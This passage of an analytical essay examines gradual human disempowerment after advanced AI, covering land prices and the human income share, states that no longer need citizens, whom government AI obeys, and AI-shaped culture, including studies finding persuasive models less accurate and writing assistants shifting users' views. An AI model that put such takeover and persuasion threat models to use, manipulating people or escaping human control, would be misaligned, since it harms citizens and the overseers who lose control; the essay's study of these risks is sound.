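Even a small rent could be a lot of money if the economy grows enough. Suppose the economy grows 1,000-fold, which takes about ten doublings, while the human share of income falls from 60 per cent, roughly what labour receives now, to 1 per cent. Human income would still rise about 17-fold, from 0.6 to 10 times the economy's original total income. (If people's income from capital is included, the human share starts closer to 100 per cent and falls further.) People could buy far more of anything that machines can make cheaply.

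But machines can't make more land. If all buyers spend the same fraction of their income on land, each group's share of the land equals its share of income. The share that people can buy falls from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, because their incomes rise 17-fold while the price of land rises 1,000-fold.

Even if people spent everything they had on land while other buyers spent a tenth of their income on it, people would get about 9 per cent of the land. That is less than a sixth of what they could afford at the start, and they would have no money left for food.

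Such a squeeze would probably come late. Families that own their homes don't have to buy them again, so tenants, young people and owners who pay tax on the value of their land would suffer first. Trammell and Patel note that only about 5 per cent of the world's income today comes from natural resources of all kinds, and that the price of the median US house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Duvenaud, too, expects a long and comfortable period before the economy has doubled often enough for land or power to run short. By then, people might be able to grow their food on much less land.

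In a very rich economy, a little generosity could also be enough to support everybody. According to a calculation in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, if American billionaires spent 1 per cent of their wealth on foreigners, their wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If their wealth doubled every few months, this wouldn't take long. But the calculation measures wealth by what it can buy for human needs, and wealth measured that way grows more slowly if land becomes very expensive.

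Loyal AI systems that outbid people for land would do so on behalf of companies and their owners. So a village that can't afford its fields would lose them to somebody else's data centre, and a government could tax its owner.

### How the human share could fall

If people own all the machines and receive everything the machines earn, the human share of income is 100 per cent, whatever happens to wages. That share could fall to 1 per cent only if AI systems owned property themselves, companies kept their profits, or owners who spend their income lost their share of wealth to others who reinvest.

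The law could let AI systems run companies without letting them own anything outright. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the A-corp, a new kind of company run by AI systems. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, but identifiable humans would have to own it. They propose it mainly so that courts can trace harm to somebody and take money from the company responsible. Humans would legally keep their share, but AI managers would control money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect those managers to guard these resources carefully because they need them for their goals. Whether the owners benefit then depends on whether the managers' goals match the owners'.

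People might also give AI systems property on purpose, without any system disobeying them. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful future in which humans and AI systems share power and both benefit. Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, and in his story people gradually come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend part of the economy's income on their own preferences. One of his critics imagined owners accepting a bargain in which they are rich for a hundred years and then their AI systems take over.

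Millidge reasons that once machines can own things, the original owners' share of wealth shrinks each time the economy renews itself unless they capture all of the new wealth. If they keep 99 per cent of their share each time, it halves in 69 rounds. He guesses that established owners today capture less than half of new value. If they keep half of their share each time, it falls from 60 per cent to below 1 per cent in six rounds. Davidson's point about subsistence wages is a partial answer, since machines that earn only their running costs can't save. But, as another commenter noted, some companies earn more than their costs and grow despite competition, and some AI systems could do the same.

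Companies could also reduce the human share by keeping their profits. A company that earns 100 and pays out 1 still belongs to its shareholders, who get richer on paper and can sell shares if they want cash. They lose from retained profits only if they can't get at the money or decide what the company does with it. Millidge doubts that they could, because investors spread across many companies have little reason to watch any one of them, and managers know far more about the company. An AI system that is loyal to the company won't necessarily advise the board to pay out profits. Trusts and foundations raise the same problem. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to funds that commit to spending slowly, including family trusts whose heirs have no right to spend the money quickly.

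Differences in saving rates can shift shares of wealth without any change in the law. If two equally rich groups both earn 20 per cent a year on their capital, but one reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other only 50 per cent, their wealth grows by 18 and 10 per cent a year. After 50 years, the group that spends more is about 117 times richer than it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to under 3 per cent. The effect was small in Christiano's calculation, where the reinvestment rates differed by only 4 percentage points, compared with 40 in this example.

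If the heavy savers are people, the result is concentration of power, and humanity as a whole has lost nothing. Humanity's share falls only if the saver is something other than a living person, such as a trust bound to reinvest forever, a company that never pays out its profits or a machine with its own account. Davidson is right that loyal AI doesn't create any of these by itself, so his objection fails only if people create them, which they might do for ordinary reasons such as protecting a family fortune.

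### Giving everyone a share

Davidson also proposes a remedy for people who own nothing. The state would tax AI, give everybody some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. Everyone would then have an income from capital, and the state wouldn't have to redistribute money each year.

The spending rule is too generous because a fund that pays out its whole return never grows. If the fund starts with a fifth of all capital in an economy that grows by 10 per cent a year, its share falls below a five-hundredth after 50 years. Its owners would be as well off as at the start, at least until land prices rose. To keep its share, the fund has to reinvest enough of its return to grow as fast as the economy and pay out only the rest.

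Growiec and colleagues compared the main proposals in September 2026. In their model, production needs both software and physical equipment such as chips and robots. Once AI can do all essential work, software becomes plentiful because it is easy to copy, and its share of income falls towards zero. The share going to equipment, which is harder to multiply, rises towards 100 per cent. They therefore expect a tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, to reduce inequality only temporarily. The effect of taxes on land and energy should last longer, but as Trammell and Patel point out, a tax can't raise more than the resource earns, which for now is about 5 per cent of income.

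Two policies do best in the survey. One is *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. In one version, large companies hand over part of their stock market value to a public fund, which issues equal shares to all. The other is a *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxing capital. Growiec and colleagues warn that a payment fixed in money would soon be worth little in a growing economy, so it would have to rise with income from capital, which capital owners would lobby against. Payments from universal basic capital would rise automatically, but ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell or accumulate their holdings.

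These conclusions come from a deliberately simple model that shows the direction of effects but not their size. The model also measures inequality among people, not human control. In one scenario, AI systems own property and their part of the economy outgrows the human part. Inequality among humans may then fall because the AI systems get most of the new wealth. A right to income also doesn't give people shareholder voting rights. Trammell and Patel argue that spreading economic power widely means redistributing capital itself.

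A government that tries this may drive capital away. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of it after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes one year. Automated factories can also go almost anywhere, because they don't need skilled workers nearby. Trammell and Patel's paper and the 2026 survey therefore both conclude that countries would have to coordinate their taxes. Trammell and Patel expect coordination to become harder as the rewards for staying out grow.

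Poorer countries have a problem that no domestic fund can solve. They have been catching up with richer ones partly by importing machines for their workers to use, which won't help them catch up once machines don't need workers. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality within such a country is the same whether the profits go to foreign owners or to autonomous machines. The people there could lose their economic influence even if humans still received all of the world's income. Where a national fund is possible, people would depend on their government to protect it and keep paying them, even after the government no longer needed their work or taxes.

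## A state that no longer needs its citizens

Governments, like employers, depend on people who could refuse to help. They need money, most of which comes from people's work and spending. They also need soldiers and police who will carry out orders, and officials who will turn laws into permits, tax bills and court rulings. If machines generated the money and did these jobs, a government could function with hardly any help from the people it governs.

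### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Most European governments tax labour more heavily than capital, so their revenue falls relative to the size of the economy when income moves from workers to the owners of machines. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the EU economy would grow by 12 per cent under a modest wave of automation, in which machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services. In that scenario, government deficits still rise by nearly 1 per cent of output if public services keep up with what a richer population wants, but fall by 1.5 per cent of output if governments hold services at their present level.

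Larger changes would alter who pays for the state. In a hypothetical example, a government taxes labour income at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. If workers earn 60 of every 100 units of income, it collects 24 from them and 8 from capital. If their share falls to 30, it collects 12 and 14, so its revenue drops from 32 to 26. To get back to 32, it has to raise the tax on capital to about 29 per cent. Workers then supply three-eighths of its revenue instead of three-quarters, so the tax rise that restores the budget also gives the government less reason to worry about whether people have jobs.

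Soldiers matter because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Leaders with obedient armed drones wouldn't have needed the unit's cooperation. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which military power no longer depends on population size. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also notes that the samurai lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them. Autonomous weapons could take away the value to the state that rifles gave ordinary people.

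Officials can resist a government more quietly, since a clerk can lose a file and a judge can rule against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, while other AI systems do much of the work of carrying out those laws. Davidson answers in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this would be an improvement if the systems were well aligned, because they would be more competent and better motivated than people. He may well be right about the quality of the work. A citizen who waits nine months for a disability payment would gain a lot from an office that never loses a form, but the same office would also carry out an unjust order immediately.

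### Why rulers began to bargain

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that Europeans gained rights because their rulers needed resources for war. In his account, rulers had to prepare for war because their neighbours did, and war cost more than they had. They took men, food and money from their subjects, who hid their goods, dodged service or rebelled. Putting down every revolt was expensive, so rulers bargained, accepting assemblies that voted on taxes and courts that heard complaints. When states replaced hired soldiers with mass armies of their own citizens, they needed far more cooperation and had to offer more in return.

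Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, living on old fees and levies that didn't need its approval. In 1640 he needed money for a war against the Scots, so he had to call Parliament back, and its members used the chance to demand limits on his power. A king with his own income and a robot army could have fought the war without calling them.

Duvenaud also emphasizes competition in his interview with Rob Wiblin. He argues that countries gained an edge in war and production by schooling their people and letting them share in power, and others had to keep up. Carvalho puts more weight on fear, arguing that the advanced economies built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions. The difference matters because people can have leverage by being useful or by being dangerous, and a government that no longer needs anyone's work may still have to worry about mass unrest.

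Neither kind of leverage guarantees rights. Russia's rulers relied on serfs for soldiers and grain for centuries without giving them a vote. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay claimed more modestly that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, because they needed them. That protection is unreliable, since famines under Stalin and Mao killed millions of people whose labour the state was counting on, but losing it would still hurt people who have little other protection.

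### States that live on oil

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from its people's work. It is the closest thing to a state that doesn't need its citizens. Political scientists have argued for decades about how oil affects governments.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. He suggested three reasons. Oil governments can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. They can also afford strong security forces. And oil wealth doesn't draw people into the skilled, specialised jobs that have accompanied demands for democracy elsewhere.

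Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between resource wealth and authoritarianism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country with oil may have been autocratic long before anyone drilled there, so comparing it with a country that has none can mislead. They instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. Countries that came to rely more on resources did not become more authoritarian, and in many tests they became more democratic.

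Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect exists, but only from about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies ran much of the world's oil industry and kept a large part of the profit. Governments then took over the industry. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on who collects the money. Applied to AI, it suggests that a state would become independent of its people only if it could tax or own the AI companies. If the companies kept the profits, they would gain that independence instead.

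The effect also varies a great deal between countries. In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine cite work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one autocrat in charge from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Irwin, Wu and Barez write in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that most people in Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

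Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states prefer to share oil wealth with as few people as possible, but that a credible threat of revolt makes them more generous. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970, during a rebellion in the south. He built clinics for subjects who weren't especially useful to him but could be dangerous.

The small Gulf states complicate the theory further. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. The economy would stop without these migrant workers, yet they have few rights and the government can send them home. Citizens receive generous benefits even though the economy could largely do without their labour. Evidently, a group can be indispensable while each of its members is easy to replace, and a government can look after people because it regards them as its own, even if it doesn't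 need them and gives them little political power.

Norway, the exception usually cited, has remained a rich democracy even though its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

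Norway's success is encouraging for today's democracies because it shows that good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway is only a mild test, since no democracy has yet had to survive without needing its people at all. Only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil. The government still depends on taxing ordinary work and business, and it still needs Norwegians to nurse, teach, police and fight.

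### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine use the term *intelligence curse* for what happens when powerful actors, such as states and companies, have AI that does people's work and so lose their incentive to invest in people. They argue that such actors currently care about people because people bring in money and affect whether the actors stay in power. A government funded by income tax recovers some of the cost of a school when the pupils grow up and earn, but one funded by taxes from AI companies gets more revenue from helping those companies build data centres than from funding schools.

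Drago and Laine argue that a government with no financial reason to educate children may not pay for human teachers, even if parents insist on them. This is their answer to the claim that certain jobs will stay human because customers want them to.

They expect the curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they need people to pump it, guard it and keep the accounts. AI doesn't run out and could do all of those jobs. Another essay in *The Intelligence Curse* adds that political power could come to depend on land, capital, resources and control over AI, without requiring the support of ordinary people. The pair suggest watching tax revenue to tell whether this is happening. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue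 from oil.

Their evidence varies in quality. They describe the poverty of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has some $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, but minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and the country has also been through long wars. The comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea is more useful, and it shows that the same income can lead to very different policies.

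They don't expect the threat of revolt to keep pushing rulers to invest in their people, as it did in Oman. A ruler who gives way to such a threat still has no financial reason to invest in people, and he can return to repression later. AI would also help him spot conspirators early, and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. They conclude that autocracies with this kind of AI will succumb to the curse and that escaping it probably requires democracy.

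Democracies already spend heavily on people who will never repay the money, such as pensioners. Governments of every party are afraid to cut pensions, because pensioners vote and their children don't want to support them alone. So a missing financial incentive isn't enough to make an elected government abandon its people unless something also weakens the vote.

Duvenaud argues that a government can put up with protests today because most people have jobs to go to and can't block roads all week. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing but free time, he argues, the same freedoms would bring the state down, so it would restrict them. It would also lose less by restricting them, since it would no longer need people to travel freely to work. Voters might keep electing politicians who promised to keep humans in control, but competition with other countries might prevent all of them from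 keeping that promise.

Wiblin saw a tension in Duvenaud's account, in which people lose their political power because they have become such effective activists. Duvenaud accepted this description. But people who can bring down the state are in a strong bargaining position, as the Omanis were. They could use that position to win guarantees if unemployment spreads while the police are still human, but may have nothing left to bargain with if machines take over policing first.

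### Living on payments from the state

The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to pay everyone an income, which protects people from the market but makes them depend on the state. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit called the state a "more load-bearing component" of such a society. A worker who quarrels with an employer can look for another one, but a person who lives on a government payment has no other payer, and the same government runs the police and the courts. It would have little need to censor a journalist if it could stop her payment the week after she published an embarrassing story, call this an error, and take a year to decide her appeal.

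Spreading ownership of capital would reduce this danger, though the state would still have to enforce the owners' rights. Irwin and colleagues want governments to start taxing the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense because voters can get better terms while the state still needs them. But a later government could keep the tax and spend the money on something else, unless the law made that very difficult.

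Duvenaud thinks that universal payments would also change how people feel about each other's freedom. When people create their own wealth, a neighbour's success takes nothing from them. If everybody lived on a fixed sum divided up by the government, one group could get more only if another got less. He compares the population to baby birds in a nest, all cheeping for the same food. An eloquent or well-organised neighbour would become a threat, and so would that neighbour's freedom of speech. The government would also have to decide which ways of life deserve support, so each group would have a reason to argue that the others deserve less.

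He then allowed that the argument might not be decisive, because people could campaign together for a larger total, which would leave all of them better off. Another reply is that the government can pay everyone the same amount, so that it doesn't have to judge anybody's way of life. Some people, such as those with disabilities, would still need more.

Alaska has tried something like this on a small scale. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend has to compete with other spending. In 2018 a candidate won the governorship after promising a full dividend, then proposed deep cuts to the state university and other services. Alaskans did unite behind a larger payment, as Duvenaud's qualification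 suggests, but even with wages to live on, they ended up in a fight over a limited budget, as his original argument suggests.

### Whom a government's AI obeys

An AI system that works for a government needs a more exact principal than "the government", which so far has meant a single actor with a single will. Suppose a president tells the tax authority's AI system to audit the companies that paid for a rival's campaign. A system that serves the president would start the audits. One that serves the tax authority as an institution might refuse because the scandal would damage the authority, or might agree if the president had promised a bigger budget.

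In the exchange with Davidson, Kulveit said he expected institutions to have AI systems that serve the institutions' own interests, whoever is nominally in charge. He thought the head of a large organisation already often serves it more than they control it. He argued that it would be bad for the US government's systems to be loyal either to the government as a whole or to a particular person, such as the president. In the first case, human office-holders would end up approving decisions that the systems had already made. In the second, the republic would turn into a personal dictatorship, which he expected both the state and the citizens to fight.

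Davidson asked how the first outcome could come about. He asked why the people in office would set up a system that ignores them, and why they wouldn't change its goals when they saw what was happening. He also asked why a system that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting the people.

The answer to Davidson's second question is uncomfortable because somebody has to decide what the state's interests are and put them into the system, and "protect the people" can be interpreted in many ways. A system could protect people from crime by recording everything they say. The first question is harder to answer. Officials do sometimes set up bodies that they can't overrule, such as independent central banks, but legislatures can change the law that governs those banks. A government would have to give up that power as well, or leave it unused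 for so long that nobody remembered how to use it.

Kulveit's two options leave out an arrangement in which AI systems follow the constitutional division of power between offices. The president's system would obey the president only within the law, the legislature would have its own system to investigate the executive, and the courts would have another. When the president ordered the audits, the tax authority's system would refuse and tell the legislature. This would preserve something like the reluctance of human officials today. It would depend on the legislature and the courts controlling their own systems, and a president who appointed the people maintaining all the systems could undo it.

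### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit's main evidence that office-holders could become figureheads is the British monarchy. British officials do many things in the king's name, but he decides hardly any of them. Kulveit asked why anyone would expect formal power to keep giving its holders real power.

The commenter who pointed to the execution of Charles I and the removal of James II concluded that monarchs gave up power because of violence or the fear of it. Charles II had to accept tighter limits when he regained the throne, and the king who replaced James gave up more. Later British monarchs also had the example of Louis XVI, who was executed after resisting his own assembly. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be machines violently taking over some countries while the rest surrendered in fear, which would be a conventional AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of power.

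Violence settled who would win, but it doesn't explain everything that followed. Several of the crown's powers lapsed over more than a century without another king being executed. Queen Anne refused her assent to a bill in 1708, and no monarch has done so since. In 1760 George III gave Parliament the income from the crown's lands in return for a fixed yearly payment, which made him rely on the body his predecessors had fought. William IV dismissed a government in 1834, but the voters didn't give its replacement a majority, and no monarch has tried it again.

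Another participant added that medieval kings were useful to the nobles, who needed someone above them to settle their disputes, and that kings who tried to rule absolutely undermined this reason for having a king.

But kings lost their power to Parliament, whose members had ambitions, money and soldiers of their own. A loyal AI civil service would have no ambitions apart from its principal's, so it couldn't take power as Parliament did. A minister might come to sign 400 decisions a day without reading them and no longer employ anyone who could suggest alternatives. Unlike George III, though, she could have the system explain the decisions and reverse the ones she disliked. The monarchy's decline is therefore weak evidence that a ruler whose servants were all obedient would become a figurehead.

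### Who still has power

Davidson accepts much of the argument about the state. He agrees that governments have less reason to serve citizens whose work has lost its value, and that power could collect in the hands of a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He distinguishes this route to concentrated power from an AI-assisted coup because nobody has to plan it. But he doesn't accept that the people at the top would lose power too. They would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that futures in which every human loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

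One reply was that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers or ignore good ones, so an honest warning might not help. That is true, and it explains how a particular leader could make a disastrous mistake, but it is a weaker explanation of why the leaders of all the major powers would ignore the same warning about their own positions for decades.

Obedient machines would let the group at the top shrink. A dictator today has to keep generals, police chiefs and tax collectors content, because any of them could turn on him. If loyal machines did those jobs, he could dismiss these officials until only he and a few others gave the orders. Citizens would have no more say than in a state that nobody controlled, though they could hope that his successor would be better. The ruler himself would lose control only if the machines were loyal to the state itself and no person could redirect them,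 and the people in office would have to allow that while they could still prevent it.

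## A culture made mostly by machines

People who keep their money and votes can still lose influence if somebody else shapes what they want to buy and whom they want to vote for. Much of that shaping happens through culture, which Kulveit and colleagues take to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. They argue that ideas have always needed living people to carry them, which has limited how harmful ideas could get, and that machines could remove this limit.

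### How ideas spread and die out

The argument uses ideas from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves. *Trust and Cooperation* quotes their description of culture as information that people learn from others, by teaching or imitation, and that can affect what they do. Recipes, prayers and ways of settling quarrels are all examples. People pass on some of these more often than others, so some spread and others disappear.

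An idea can spread because it appeals to people. The anthropologist William Irons, in a critique of Richerson and Boyd's book *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), notes that people tend to imitate those with high status, do what most others do, and copy whatever seems to work. These habits save a lot of trial and error, but they also spread bad ideas. A young farmer who copies the richest man in the village may copy his drinking as well as his choice of crops. Ideas can therefore spread like a virus, regardless of their effect on the people who hold them, as *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* points out.

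An idea can also spread or decline with the community that holds it. The Shakers, a Christian group that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the United States in the 19th century and now have only a handful. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because they believed a prophecy that this would raise the dead and drive out the British. Tens of thousands starved, and the prophecy lost its following.

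The Xhosa case shows that this limit is loose, because it ends a harmful idea only after the harm is done. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* calls the evidence for competition between groups irrefutable in some cases, such as farming societies displacing hunter-gatherers. But *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* notes that a custom can become stable even when it harms the people who follow it more than it helps them. The limit removes only ideas that ruin a community or weaken it so much that its neighbours overtake it.

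Even this loose limit depends on communities needing productive people. Suppose a new kind of entertainment is so absorbing that people stop working. Today, a country that adopted it would run short of food, tax revenue and soldiers, and other countries would see good reason to ban it. If machines grew the food and guarded the border, the country would look as strong as before. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls this a great point, though he disputes most of the argument about culture.

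Machines could also keep an idea going without believers. The Shakers' teaching faded as the Shakers died, but an AI system with a budget and instructions to preach could continue after the last believer died. If AI systems do what their principals want, somebody has to give those instructions, but that could be a founder who set up a trust for the purpose and died long ago.

### Sydney, speed and a new audience

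Kulveit and colleagues expect that once machines make and pass on ideas, those that AI systems can easily understand and transmit will have an advantage. Their example is Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. It was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about them, and later models learned from that text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, would start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

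Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading because they found it funny or alarming. It was new for a personality to pass from one company's model to another's without either company intending it. People still controlled the outcome, since AI companies now usually adjust their public models to stop it from reappearing.

Culture could also change faster. A newspaper can test two headlines on its readers, but an AI system could test thousands of versions of a story and keep the one that holds attention longest. People learn to resist such tactics, as they learned to distrust spam email, but only after years of bad experience. Kulveit and colleagues worry that new tactics will appear faster than people can learn to resist them.

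Davidson doubts that culture would change so radically, because big shifts often happen when an older generation dies. A reply to his essay argued that old people mostly lose their influence long before they die, once they stop working and fall out of touch. It also argued that immigration can transform a culture without anyone dying, and that people who spend much of their time with AI systems will in effect be living among a very large number of newcomers.

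Finally, AI systems could become part of the audience for culture. If an AI assistant chooses the news its owner sees, journalists have to write for the assistant first, much as web publishers already write for search engines. Some exchanges between AI systems may never reach a person. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and a wider audience than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while having little effect on the world's direction.

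Davidson sees nothing wrong with a culture that people can't follow without help, and he wouldn't want to restrict it. He expects people to avoid the systems that carry a machine culture if they learn that it is bad for them. Avoiding those systems would protect people from harms they can recognise, but not from harms that take 20 years to show.

### Where preferences come from

Davidson's main reply is that if people still have most of the money, they will decide what sells, even if AI produces nearly everything they read and watch. He admits that some products will exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects people who fall for them to do visibly badly and lose status, and others to copy the people who choose better and flourish. Boyd and Richerson describe this kind of imitation, which in this case would work in people's favour.

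Smoking lost its glamour partly because people saw smokers get sick. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12 per cent in 2022. But the decline took more than half a century, and it also needed medical research, taxes and advertising restrictions.

The reply also fits badly with Davidson's view of the economy, in which AI systems invest people's money without supervision. Today, a man who watches videos for 14 hours a day is likely to lose his job, and his friends can see what happened. If nobody has a job and his AI system manages his savings well, he may stay as rich as his neighbours. He would still be lonely and unhealthy, and people might notice that, but they would no longer see him become poor and take it as a warning not to copy him.

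Kulveit answered that culture forms the preferences behind demand. Economists usually take those preferences as given and ask what people will buy, but whoever produces most of the culture also influences what people want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan, that often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter. The people behind them have almost no economic power and live mainly on what the platform pays for their posts. Yet Kulveit said they could influence what Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer, thinks.

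Davidson replied that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power, and that Musk remained exceptionally productive. An idea that kept Musk on his phone all day would not have spread this way. Davidson also pointed out that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture.

The example shows that wealth gives little protection against influence, though Kulveit didn't measure how much influence these accounts have. It also supports Davidson to some extent, because people who earn their living from posts have to write what their readers already enjoy. The point about ownership is weaker. A response on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that people already farm clickbait, and described hypothetical companies whose bots compete to produce the most clickable content. These bots would serve the shareholders who own them rather than the people who read the posts.

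Another commenter doubted that machines would persuade people to give up control, even if they produced nearly all content. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, whose ideas threatened it, because he was far wittier than the few writers who flattered the aristocracy. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if supporters of human control paid for 1 per cent of the content and their opponents paid for the rest, both sides could make it about as engaging as content can be. People might then prefer the side that favoured their interests. The commenter also hoped that AI writers in open competition would persuade people to give up power only if giving it up was right.

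### What a nine-minute conversation can do

In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people whom no AI had tried to persuade. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

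Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Special training helped more. The researchers had a small, freely available model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore use a highly persuasive model, as the argument about the 1 per cent requires.

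The hope that truth will win has less support. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart.

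The 2026 experiments also compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from how much material it can present in a few minutes.

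Most of the effect then wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In a separate test, AI was much better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

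So AI can change many people's minds on a political question for a while, and a few people's for months. This is much less than remaking a culture. The participants agreed to take part and heard a paid-for conversation on one side of one issue. Outside an experiment, they could stop reading, or hear the opposite case from another AI an hour later. But culture influences people through repetition, and these experiments didn't test the effect of hearing the same message every day for ten years.

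If persuasion fades, how often people hear a message matters a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does, so it may matter more for mass persuasion. This is a problem for the argument about the 1 per cent. Suppose a person sees 200 posts a day. If the platform picks posts at random, two of them will be from the supporters of human control, however good the rest of their work is. If it picks what the reader would choose on reflection, a hundred could be. So the outcome depends on who controls the selection. The companies that build the models have similar power because they can decide which positions their systems will argue for.

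The AI in these experiments worked for the researchers. A person's own loyal assistant might help by checking the claims, but the person would then have to rely on the assistant.

### Writing and speaking alike

AI can also influence people when nobody is trying to persuade them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one answer, and it affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result from two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty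 and voting rights for felons.

In those studies the researchers chose the bias, but Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked at ordinary assistants in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use AI however they liked. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 per cent more common with heavy AI use. But participants decided how much to use it, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let AI write the essay.

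A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had models from three companies revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, nearly all in the same direction. For example, one student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model asked to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

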